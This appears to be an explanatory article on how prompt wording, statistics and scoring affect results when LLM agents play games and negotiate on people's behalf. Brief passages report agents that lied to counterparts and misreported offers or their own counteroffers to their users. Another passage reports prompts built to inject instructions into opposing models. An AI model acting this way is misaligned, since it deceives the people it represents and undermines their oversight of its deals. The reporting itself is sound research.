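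The private numbers and other random events should also be the same under every prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun drew 150 sets of starting conditions for each game in advance. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025), a framework for testing models in games, uses a fixed random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same sequence of draws. A commercial model's answers may still vary even when the draws are the same.

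Reusing the deals lets the tester compare the prompts deal by deal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison because some of the luck cancels out. If the results under two prompts have equal variance and a correlation of *r* across deals, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction *r*.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the remaining randomness, unless the agent will run at that setting. At zero, a model that cooperates 60 percent of the time may always cooperate, and one that cooperates 45 percent of the time may never do so, which turns a difference of 15 points into one of 100. A real drop from 95 to 55 percent could disappear, because the model may always cooperate in both cases.

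### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true cooperation rates under two prompts, and *p* their average. By convention, testers accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, called the test's power. Each prompt then needs about

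*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent runs. For rates of 70 and 50 percent, *p* is 0.6, the square in the numerator is 3.72, and dividing by 0.2² gives 93.

| Cooperation under the first prompt | Under the second prompt | Runs needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
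| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 100% | 11 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With ten runs per prompt, a tester can reliably detect only a change about as large as a model going from making a choice half the time to always making it. The tester has only about a 13 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 50 percent. When that difference is detected, the measured gap is too large, because two sets of ten runs must differ by at least 40 percentage points to pass the significance test.

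Published studies often use samples this small. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) ran each version of its games ten times. Pooling many versions can reveal an overall pattern, but a comparison of any two versions uses only ten runs of each. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of whether models keep public promises, asked for five answers in each scenario and kept the majority choice. Keeping only the majority choice also distorts rates. An action that a model picks 70 percent of the time wins 84 percent of these votes, while one it picks 50 percent of the time still wins 50 percent, so a difference of 20 points looks like 34.

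A tester who can't guess the size of the effect can add runs gradually. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing software that uses language models, recommends continuing until the estimate reaches a precision chosen in advance or the budget runs out. Estimating a rate near 50 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 96 runs. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes statistically significant is a mistake, because anyone who checks often enough will eventually get a significant result by chance.

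### Why ten rounds are not ten runs

The formula assumes that no run affects another, but moves within a game affect one another. If a player defects for good after the first betrayal, one unlucky defection in round two decides that player's moves for the next eight rounds, so those eight moves provide little more information than the first of them alone.

Suppose each game has *m* moves and any two moves in the same game have a correlation of ρ. A total of *N* moves then carries about as much information as

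*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten games of ten rounds contain 100 moves by one player. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 18 independent moves. If all the moves in a game are the same, they are worth ten, one for each game.

The same problem affects ordinary tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Accounting for this tripled the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. A simple way to account for grouping in games is to calculate one cooperation rate per game and compare those rates. The software package *evalci* (2026) handles grouped data and sample sizes.

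Several agents in one simulation don't count as separate runs either. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then answer a short personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted more than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. Copies that wrote alone for just as long also shifted, and the difference between them and the copies that talked could be due to chance. So the experiment doesn't establish that discussion in particular changes a model's answers, but the eight copies still share one conversation and can drift together.

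Zheng and colleagues therefore count each simulation as one run. In a side experiment with three runs per condition, the smallest *p*-value they could have obtained was 0.10, however large the effect. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and a perfect separation is one of the two most extreme, so the minimum is 2/20. With four runs per condition, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

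Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate the standard errors of their bluffing results as if each low-number move were independent, which gives about 100 observations for each of the three prompts. In the worst case, all the moves in a game are the same, so each game counts as one observation and there are only ten per prompt. Even then, GPT-4o-mini's increase of about 60 points is 3.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

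The evidence that Claude Haiku ignores the wording is much weaker, although its two averages are nearly identical. Even if all the moves were independent, the 95 percent interval would include changes of about 14 points in either direction. In the worst case, it would include changes of up to 43 points.

### Comparing many prompts

Before comparing prompts, it helps to measure how much the results vary when the same prompt is run twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues had each of 25 models grade the same items twice with identical instructions and again with reworded ones. In one set of results, a DeepSeek model gave a summary the same rating only 63 percent of the time, whether the instructions were reworded or identical, so its low agreement under reworded instructions is not evidence that it was sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku gave the same rating 99.8 percent of the time under identical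 instructions and 79 percent under reworded ones, so the wording clearly affected its ratings. For a game, the equivalent is to run the original prompt in two separate batches and compare the cooperation rates.

Testing more prompts also makes false alarms more likely. If ten rewordings have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect at the 5 percent level is 40 percent. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5 percent. The tester ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and the tester stops at the first one that fails. Detecting a difference between 70 and 50 percent at the first threshold takes 159 runs per prompt, compared with 93 at the 5 percent level.

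The tester should choose the main comparison before seeing any results. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data, Claude Haiku bluffed in 22, 40 and 70 percent of its final-round chances under the three prompts. Each percentage is based on only nine or ten moves, but someone looking for an effect could easily take the differences as evidence of one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the plan publicly, because data from models is so cheap that researchers are tempted to keep trying analyses until one gives the result they want.

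Giving every prompt the same number of runs is wasteful if the aim is to find the best and worst. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, treat the search like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their program tests prompts in small batches and estimates how good each one is and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a plausible score for each prompt from these estimates and tests the prompt with the highest draw, so promising prompts soon get more tests than poor ones. The program uses half its runs to look for the best prompt and half to look for the worst. With GPT-3.5, it searched 320 formats for under $10 per task on average.

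*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) extends this idea to several goals under a fixed budget. Its method can search for the prompt that scores best on one measure while staying acceptable on the others, which would suit a principal who wants high profits without losing too many deals.

The highest-scoring of 50 prompts needs to be retested on a fresh set of runs, because its score probably reflects luck as well as quality. Comparing prompts in a game also requires keeping the opponent fixed and counting each whole game as one observation.

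### Reading the raw answers

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a second error, which affected their main experiment of 1,855 games among seven models. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the parser silently filled in a move.

In the bluffing game, the parser filled in a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 for 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's. In total, 29.7 percent of the recorded moves came from the parser. A claim of 1 is never a bluff, so these moves lowered the overall bluff rate, which seemed to settle at 34 percent by the last two rounds. The first version of the paper reported this as players converging on the equilibrium, but its equilibrium rate of 34 percent came from payoffs that the program never used. Among the moves that models made themselves, the bluff rate was 52 percent.

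In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parser recorded an empty answer as a defection. Kimi K2 returned nothing 78 percent of the time, and its recorded cooperation fell from 77 to 5 percent over the game. The first version of the paper described this decline as strategic timing. In an auction, the parser replaced an empty answer with the equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer appeared to play perfectly.

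The errors also distorted the results of models that had answered properly. Their ratings in the bluffing game rose by 43 to 176 points because they beat opponents that never bluffed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew several conclusions, including the claim that models good at bluffing were worse at reading a partner's confidence.

Simply looking at the moves would have revealed the problem, because 25.9 percent of the recorded claims were below the private number, which the rules forbid. Testers should also reread the original answers when the same move keeps appearing or a rate is exactly zero. A parser should record a missing answer as missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues also separate refusals from answers the parser can't read.

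Deleting the missing moves afterwards only partly fixes the problem. A model may run out of tokens mainly when the decision is hard, so the remaining answers would come mostly from easy decisions. Raising the token limit and running the games again is better.

### Is prompt sensitivity partly an artefact of scoring?

Errors like these make it unclear how much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. The dispute began with tests that have correct answers. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between fields, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B. The median difference across tasks and models was 7.5 points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases often changed which model scored best. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's average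 performance by 28 percent and raised a larger version's by 46 percent.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring. Some earlier tests accepted only an exact string of text, and others compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers instead of scoring what it would write. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another model judge whether each answer was correct. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points under the old scoring to 0.5 under the judge. On mathematics problems, a carefully written parser gave results about as stable as the judge's.

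The human check supports the judge's verdicts but also shows differences that can be lost in an average. For 73 percent of questions, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. For the other 27 percent, the wording affected whether it answered correctly. Such changes matter to a principal whose agent is negotiating one important contract, even if the average stays the same.

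Model judges are sensitive to wording too. Across four grading tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the instructions reduced a judge's agreement with itself by 3 to 18 percentage points, after subtracting the disagreement under identical instructions. The largest drop came when judges rated the coherence of summaries. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports, based on 825 test conditions and six families of judges, that equivalent instructions produce different verdicts. These findings weaken the case for using a judge as a neutral measure, but they don't refute Hua and colleagues, whose judges were given the correct answer and so had an easier task.

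The dispute continues with newer models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared the worst change of each kind with the original prompt on six multiple-choice tests. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered accuracy by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude but 5.7 for GPT-5, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. They also report that changes to the prompt explain up to half of the variation in a model's results. That share is an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once, so it includes variation due to chance.

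Scoring therefore explains a large part of the early results, especially for small models, and paraphrases often have little effect on a strong model's average accuracy. This is less reassuring for games, because a single correct answer draws responses to different wordings together, but nothing comparable keeps a bluff rate stable. In the three-prompt bluffing experiment, the models returned no empty answers and the parser could read every one, so rigid scoring can't explain why GPT-4o-mini bluffed more. The scoring error in that experiment had hidden a real effect of wording and created the appearance of another in the opposite direction.

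### Questions to ask about a published claim

Someone who reads that a model "is cooperative" or "bluffs" can ask:

- What did the prompt say, and do the payoffs in it match those in the program?
- How many wordings did the researchers try, and does the claim hold for each of them?
- Who was the opponent, and did its prompt change too?
- How many independent games are there, as opposed to moves or agents?
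- If the claim is that wording made no difference, how large a difference could the test have missed?
- How many comparisons did the researchers make, and which one did they choose in advance?
- What did the parser do with empty, cut-off or illegal answers, and how common were they for each model and prompt?
- Does the whole pattern fit the claim, or only the average? Claude Haiku's overall bluff rate of 73 percent was close to the equilibrium's 67, but it bluffed in 50 percent of rounds with a 1 and 88 percent with a 3, while an equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 and never with a 3.

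## Instructing an agent to bargain for a person

People who send an agent to negotiate for them choose its instructions, and sometimes its model, then leave it to bargain with an opponent whose instructions somebody else wrote. Researchers wrote nearly all the game prompts in the experiments described so far, so the results don't show how much prompts differ between ordinary people or how much people lose because of those differences. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer, but their results seem to conflict. In one, the outcome depended heavily on who had written the prompt. In another, agents with friendly instructions did better than agents with cold ones. In the third, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

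An instruction can concern the substance of a deal, such as prices, limits and priorities, or the style in which the agent should bargain. Suppose a seller's agent will accept no less than *s* and a buyer's agent will pay no more than *b*. If *b* is at least as high as *s*, they can agree on

price = *s* + *k*(*b* − *s*),

where *k* is the seller's share of the range between the two limits. With limits of $20 and $40 and an even split, the price is $30. A tougher style that raised *k* to 0.6 would bring in $32. Telling the agent to accept no less than $30 would bring in $35 if the agents still split the range evenly, but the seller would lose every buyer who will pay only $20 to $30. Style can also cost the seller a sale, if the other side gives up.

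### One car, many authors

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between split the $4,000 difference between the two sides.

Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and the agents bargained over several rounds with other participants' agents. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in different situations and showed examples of good and bad prompts. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes from a talk by Imas, the bad prompts only set strict limits, such as a highest price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. Participants could run as many trial negotiations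 as they liked before submitting.

Each person's bonus was the average gain of their two agents, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents always split the $4,000 evenly earned $2, and an extra $100 per deal in both roles added ten cents. The stakes were low, but everyone had the same goal, so differences in the results couldn't come from people wanting different things.

Differences between the agents' results could still come from chance variation between runs. To test this, the researchers had each agent face different opponents, and found that its results depended on who had written its prompt. The agents' outcomes were also at least as widely spread as those of people who bargained over the same car themselves, even though the agents had much more in common with one another than the people did.

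Imas reports in slides that participants' measured characteristics explained about 16.9 percent of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the prompts explained 63 percent. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so a characteristic such as gender or personality could affect the price only through the words people chose.

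The 63 percent needs some caution because an embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers, and with that many a statistical model can fit differences that arose by chance. Testing the model on new prompts would help show whether it had. The figure also doesn't identify which words mattered. The 17 percent is better evidence that the author matters and not just the prompt, because one lucky prompt wouldn't produce a pattern across people with similar traits.

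### Machine fluency

*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it serves one's objective. In the car experiment, the natural measure is the average gain of a person's agents against a common set of opponents. The researchers found that this ability varied considerably and that people's characteristics predicted it, and they warn that these differences could become a new source of inequality.

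A high score may reflect skill at buying a car rather than skill at writing for a machine. Negotiation experience was among the strongest predictors of the outcome, according to Bronevetsky, and an experienced negotiator has more to put in a playbook. But bargaining skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Gender was related to results both when people bargained in person and when their agents did, but in opposite directions. If prompts only passed on people's ability to bargain, the same gender should have done better in both cases.

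The advantage of fluency in this experiment is also partly relative. Each deal divides $4,000, so the average gain can't exceed $2,000 per side, however well everyone writes. A better prompt can increase one side's share at the other's expense, or it can prevent a negotiation from failing, which benefits both. The agents' results had a spike at an even split and another at zero, which is what both sides got without a deal, so better prompts could still have helped both sides by preventing failed negotiations.

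### Why warm agents did well

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied failed deals on a much larger scale. In February 2025, they ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. It produced 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already far from the best available at the time.

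Participants first tried out their prompts in a test environment, where their agents haggled over a used lamp. The researchers then had the agents negotiate over a table, a scenario participants hadn't seen, and gave participants feedback on the results. Before the final round, participants had five days to practise on the lamp and on a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. In the final, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice.

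The lamp, table and chair negotiations were about price alone, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues, which let both sides gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares most about moving in early might accept a higher rent from a landlord who cares most about money.

GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs, and on dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own. An agent could score high on both. The researchers then estimated how each score was related to the results:

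result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents claimed more value in price negotiations and earned more points in contract negotiations. Among completed contract deals, warmer agents earned fewer points, but they did better overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but they tended to have longer conversations, which were more likely to end without a deal.

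Comparing only completed deals can't prove that warm agents gave more away, because they may have closed deals that cold agents would not have. In an invented example, a cold agent closes 75 of 100 negotiations and earns 54 points in each. A warm agent earns the same 54 points in those 75 negotiations and closes 15 more, with difficult opponents, for 20 points each. The warm agent averages only 48.3 points per deal, although it conceded nothing that the cold agent had won. If failed negotiations count as zero, the warm agent averages 43.5 points per negotiation and the cold agent 40.5.

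The extra deals in this example are worth having only if the agent has no alternative worth more than 20 points. A tenant with only one possible flat should probably use a warm agent, but a seller with five interested buyers can risk losing one of them.

The researchers didn't assign warmth at random either, so people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written clearer ones or included better advice. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked their opponents more and used more positive language, and all three were associated with reaching deals. Questions may help because the answers reveal which concessions matter little to the other side. If so, a polite agent that asked no questions would gain much less. An experiment could test this by adding an instruction to ask questions to some prompts and an instruction to thank the opponent to others.

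Some prompt writers used tactics that have no counterpart in bargaining between people. They told their agents to reason step by step before replying, to conceal their strategy, or to insert text that the opposing model might mistake for an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues report that these tactics also affected performance. People therefore can't rely on politeness to protect them, since the opposing agent's prompt may be designed to take control of the conversation.

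### A market where aggressive instructions made no clear difference

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used each interview to create a prompt for that person's agent. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting the employees again.

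The company ran the market four times and treated one run as real. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. Two runs, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus, and didn't know which they had.

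Some participants wanted a gentle agent. One explained that the buyers would be coworkers and that it was important not to seem like a haggler. Another participant, by contrast, asked the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions were no more likely to sell, and buyers who gave them didn't pay significantly less. The aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

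The choice of model did matter. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did.

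Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer was Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer was also Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of a weaker buyer in the item-by-item comparison, so part of it probably comes from differences in which items were sold.

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. But the sample is too small to show that people had no preference, because the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be from about 42 to 76 percent.

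Someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 may be quite pleased. But that one sale doesn't help them judge their instructions, because they never see what price another prompt or model would have gotten.

### Why the results differ

| | *Agentic Interactions* | MIT competition | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | Written by the participant | Written by the participant | Built by Anthropic from an interview by Claude |
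| Practice beforehand | Unlimited trial runs | Test environment and feedback from an earlier round | None |
| Goal | The same for everyone | The same within each role | Each person's own wishes |
| After a failed negotiation | Both sides gained nothing | The pair ended without a deal | The agent could approach someone else |
| Instructions compared | Whole prompts | Degrees of warmth and dominance | A request for aggressive bargaining or none |

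The interviews in Project Deal may have reduced the effect of differences in people's skill at writing prompts. A participant who would have written "sell my bike for a good price" had to answer questions about the price and the approach, so their agent started with much the same kind of information as everyone else's. In the car experiment, the same person would have had to think of those points alone. If this explanation is right, an interview is an easy way to compensate for low machine fluency. This is still a conjecture, because no study has compared how the same people's agents do with instructions from an interview and with instructions the people wrote unaided.

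A warm agent's main advantage in the competition was avoiding failed negotiations, but a Project Deal agent that lost one buyer could wait for the next. Warmth should therefore matter less there, and so should aggression, whose main drawback is losing deals. Most of the participants' agents also dealt with copies of the same model, and aggression will be less effective against a model that responds by calmly restating its price. Neither idea has been tested directly.

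Anthropic also had much better evidence on models than on instructions. It assigned the models at random and could compare the same item across runs. Because it didn't assign the instructions, it could measure their effect only by comparing different people who were selling different things. With only 69 people, that comparison could easily miss an effect as large as the model's, which was two or three dollars. Aggressive instructions may therefore have had a useful effect even though Anthropic found no significant one, and its conclusion that the model mattered much more than the prompt is stronger than its data support.

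The used-car study also seems to conflict with Project Deal on the effect of better models. According to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference". Both results could be right. If every agent in a market gets a better model, buyers and sellers improve together and the average split may not change, whereas in the mixed runs of Project Deal, strong agents faced weak ones.

Other experiments also suggest that the stronger side has an advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), agents negotiated over real consumer products, and weaker sellers earned up to 14 percent less profit than in evenly matched negotiations, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, found that more capable models realized more of the possible gains and more reliably refused contracts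 that would leave them worse off.

### Prices, plans and adjectives

The aggressive sellers' higher asking prices accounted for almost all of the extra $6 they got, which suggests that the content of an instruction matters more than its style. But people who asked for $26 more may have owned better things, so the asking price itself may not have raised the sale price. A proper test would give the same agent the same item with two different asking prices, which Project Deal didn't do.

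The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, describes research in which users who gave their buying agents high budgets paid about 10 percent more for the same products than users who gave low ones. The prompt told the agents to get the best deal they could, but an agent with a high budget quickly accepted once the price fell to that amount. A budget meant only as an upper limit can therefore act as a target. The agents also revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite an instruction to keep them secret.

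A buyer can respond by giving the agent a lower limit than their real one. This protects them from overpaying but also rules out some deals they would have liked, just as raising the minimum to $30 did for the seller. The buyer can instead state their real limit, a separate target, and a rule for moving between them. For example, someone who would pay up to $400 for a bike might give the agent that limit but tell it to open at $250, raise the offer only in return for a concession, and go above $350 only if the seller is about to leave.

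Such a rule doesn't fit the distinction between substance and style, because it is neither a price limit nor a tone of voice. In the car experiment, everyone had the same goal and the same fallback prices, so differences in substance can't explain why the results depended on who wrote the instructions. Most of the difference presumably came from how people told their agents to open, concede and respond. Project Deal tested only the effect of aggressive instructions. "Negotiate hard" doesn't specify how to bargain, so the agent may do roughly what it would have done anyway.

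Anthropic's agents could follow a request about style. One employee, Rowan, asked for the manner of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent kept it up throughout, even describing itself wiping away a tear while haggling over a folding bike. It also bargained competently, pointing out the bike's faults and offering $55 against an asking price of $75, and the two sides settled on $65. There is no sign that the cowboy voice affected the price much, although it changed nearly every sentence of the conversation.

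Instructions should cover delay as well as price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached agreement in 98 to 99 percent of cases and realized about 95 percent of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, compared with one or one and a half for a rational benchmark, and only two-thirds of the possible gains remained after losses from delay were included. A principal who looks only at the final price would miss most of that loss.

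Principals also don't always want the best price. The participant in Project Deal who didn't want to seem like a haggler may have been happy to give up a few dollars for good relations with coworkers. Someone with that goal should judge the agent partly on its manners, and a study that measures only dollars will count such a deal as a failure even when the agent did what the person wanted.

### Advice, feedback or full delegation

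All of these agents bargained alone once they had their instructions. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much people gain by staying involved. Their 243 participants played in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each game lasted nine turns. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade.

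Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an advisor, it recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already planned. As a delegate, it chose and made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. On every turn, players could choose to act without help.

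The researchers measured the group's total gain as a share of the most it could have earned if everyone's chip values had been known. In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI had reached 0.537.

| Help available | Change from people alone | *p*-value after correcting for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 1.0 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 1.0 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.10 |

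The delegate's effect is significant at the usual threshold before the correction (*p* = 0.034) but not after it. The comparison also relies on 72 people from a different experiment, so the gain is plausible but not certain.

Participants preferred the advisor, although they earned the most on average in the games with a delegate. About half of the delegate's benefit went to the players who used it and the rest to others in the group. Delegates proposed more trades that left both sides better off, so even players who acted alone received better offers. In the car negotiation, a better agent for the seller mostly meant a worse price for the buyer, but in a game with many possible trades, a player can benefit from an opponent's good agent.

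This doesn't mean that people should always delegate negotiation. The experiment gave every chip an exact value, so players never had to explain what they wanted. Those who delegated avoided their own mistakes in choosing trades without making new ones in writing instructions. Someone who uses an agent to sell a bicycle to a coworker has to put their preferences into words first. If they leave something out, an agent that nobody can stop will act on the incomplete instructions. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

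### When the user stays available

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested an arrangement between these extremes, in which the agent bargains but can consult its user. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In half the negotiations, the agent worked alone from a written description of the user's preferences. In the other half, one side's agent could instead question a user with the same preferences before and during the negotiation, and the user had to approve the final deal. The opposing agent ran on the same model and had no user.

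Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7 percent on average, but the effect depended heavily on the game.

| Game | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|
| Buying and selling one good | +35.8% |
| Dividing $100 | +25.9% |
| Service contract | +19.2% |
| Bicycle sale | +12.4% |
| Car sale | +1.4% |
| Dividing camping supplies | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

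The largest gains came where the two sides divided a single sum. In the two games without a significant change, each side valued the items differently, and a good result depended on finding trades that suited both. Agents bargaining for a user also made more aggressive opening offers on average, and such offers were associated with higher payouts across the games. If both agents bargained for a user, much of the gain in the simple games would probably cancel out, since one side's extra money came from the other.

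The user's presence alone didn't help. When the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the payout fell by 0.3 percent. When the user instead participated fully in the opening conversation and sent only neutral messages after that, the payout rose by 7.0 percent, about half the full gain. An early conversation can therefore help more than a written description of the same preferences. This makes it more plausible that the interviews in Project Deal improved the agents' instructions, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

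GPT-5.6 Terra simulated all the users in this experiment, which is a serious limitation because an agent that consulted its user also got a second opinion from a capable model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker agents, gained 19.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra, in effect advised by a copy of itself, gained 9.6 percent, so advice from a stronger model can't be the whole explanation. But Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent, which could be due to chance. A human user might give worse advice than the simulated one, or might know things about their own wishes that no description contains.

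*Choose Your Agent* found the largest gains when people couldn't interfere, while Pan and colleagues found gains when the user took part. The most likely reason is that people in the chip game traded less well than the model, while Pan and colleagues' simulated users bargained competently and gave useful guidance. If so, whether a person should stay involved depends on whether they know something the agent doesn't. People usually know their own priorities better than the agent does but may well be worse at choosing the next offer, so a reasonable compromise would be a long conversation at the start and a veto at the end. No experiment has tested that combination with real people.

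The user's presence also made the agents less honest. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the transcripts for false statements, invented urgency and offers outside the agreed terms. Such behavior toward the other side roughly doubled when the agent had a user. One agent, for instance, threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. Agents also misled their own users in 14.3 percent of games, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48, or by claiming to have made a counteroffer when they hadn't.

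An agent without a user can't mislead one, so the 14.3 percent has no baseline. The increase in misleading the other side is more informative, and it persisted when the user was passive and after the researchers accounted for longer conversations. Misleading behavior wasn't associated with higher payouts, so a principal can't detect it from the results, and tolerating it wouldn't get them a better price.

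The simulated users couldn't read the messages between the two agents, so they had to rely on their own agent's account of the negotiation when approving the final deal. A real user can ask for the full conversation and check the offers before agreeing. Doing so here would have exposed both the missing counteroffer and the misreported $48.

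## When models play against other models

When both sides of a negotiation or a market use agents, each agent's moves become part of the other's prompt. If the wording of one agent's prompt makes it defect slightly more often, its partner sees those defections in the history and may defect in return, which the first agent then sees in its own prompt. After several rounds, the effect of the wording can be much larger than in a test against a fixed opponent, or it can nearly disappear.

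### How an effect grows or fades

In a hypothetical example, a model cooperates 95 percent of the time after its partner has cooperated and 20 percent after its partner has defected. A new prompt wording lowers both figures by ten points, to 85 and 10. The model's cooperation rate then falls by ten points whether its partner is a program that always cooperates or one that always defects.

Now let two copies of the model play each other with the same prompt, and call the two figures *a* and *b*. If each copy cooperates with probability *x* in one round, each cooperates with probability *b* + (*a* − *b*)*x* in the next. The rate stops changing when

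*x* = *b* / (1 − (*a* − *b*)).

Under the old wording this is 0.20/0.25, or 80 percent. Under the new wording it is 0.10/0.25, or 40 percent, so a ten-point drop has become a forty-point drop. If both copies open by cooperating, the gap between the wordings grows from 10 points in the second round to 17.5 in the third and 37 in the tenth.

The feedback multiplies the original effect by 1/(1 − (*a* − *b*)), which is 4 here because the model responds strongly to its partner's last move. If a model ignores its partner, *a* equals *b* and the effect stays the same size. If it tends to do the opposite of what its partner did, perhaps because it exploits partners who cooperate, *a* − *b* is negative and the effect shrinks. Because cooperation can't rise above 100 percent, two wordings that both lead to nearly full cooperation between copies will look the same, even if the model would treat a hostile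 opponent very differently under each.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues measured how much this matters for real models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. They wrote their strategic persona as prose, a bulleted list, and a table, and ran each version 30 times with two copies of a model. GPT-5.2 cooperated with itself in 98.2 percent of rounds with the prose persona, but in 23.0 percent with the list. Each copy also earned 1.48 points less per round with the list, a loss of about half the reward for mutual cooperation, although the persona's stated aim was to maximize long-term payoff.

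The table gives the change in cooperation from the prose version, in percentage points.

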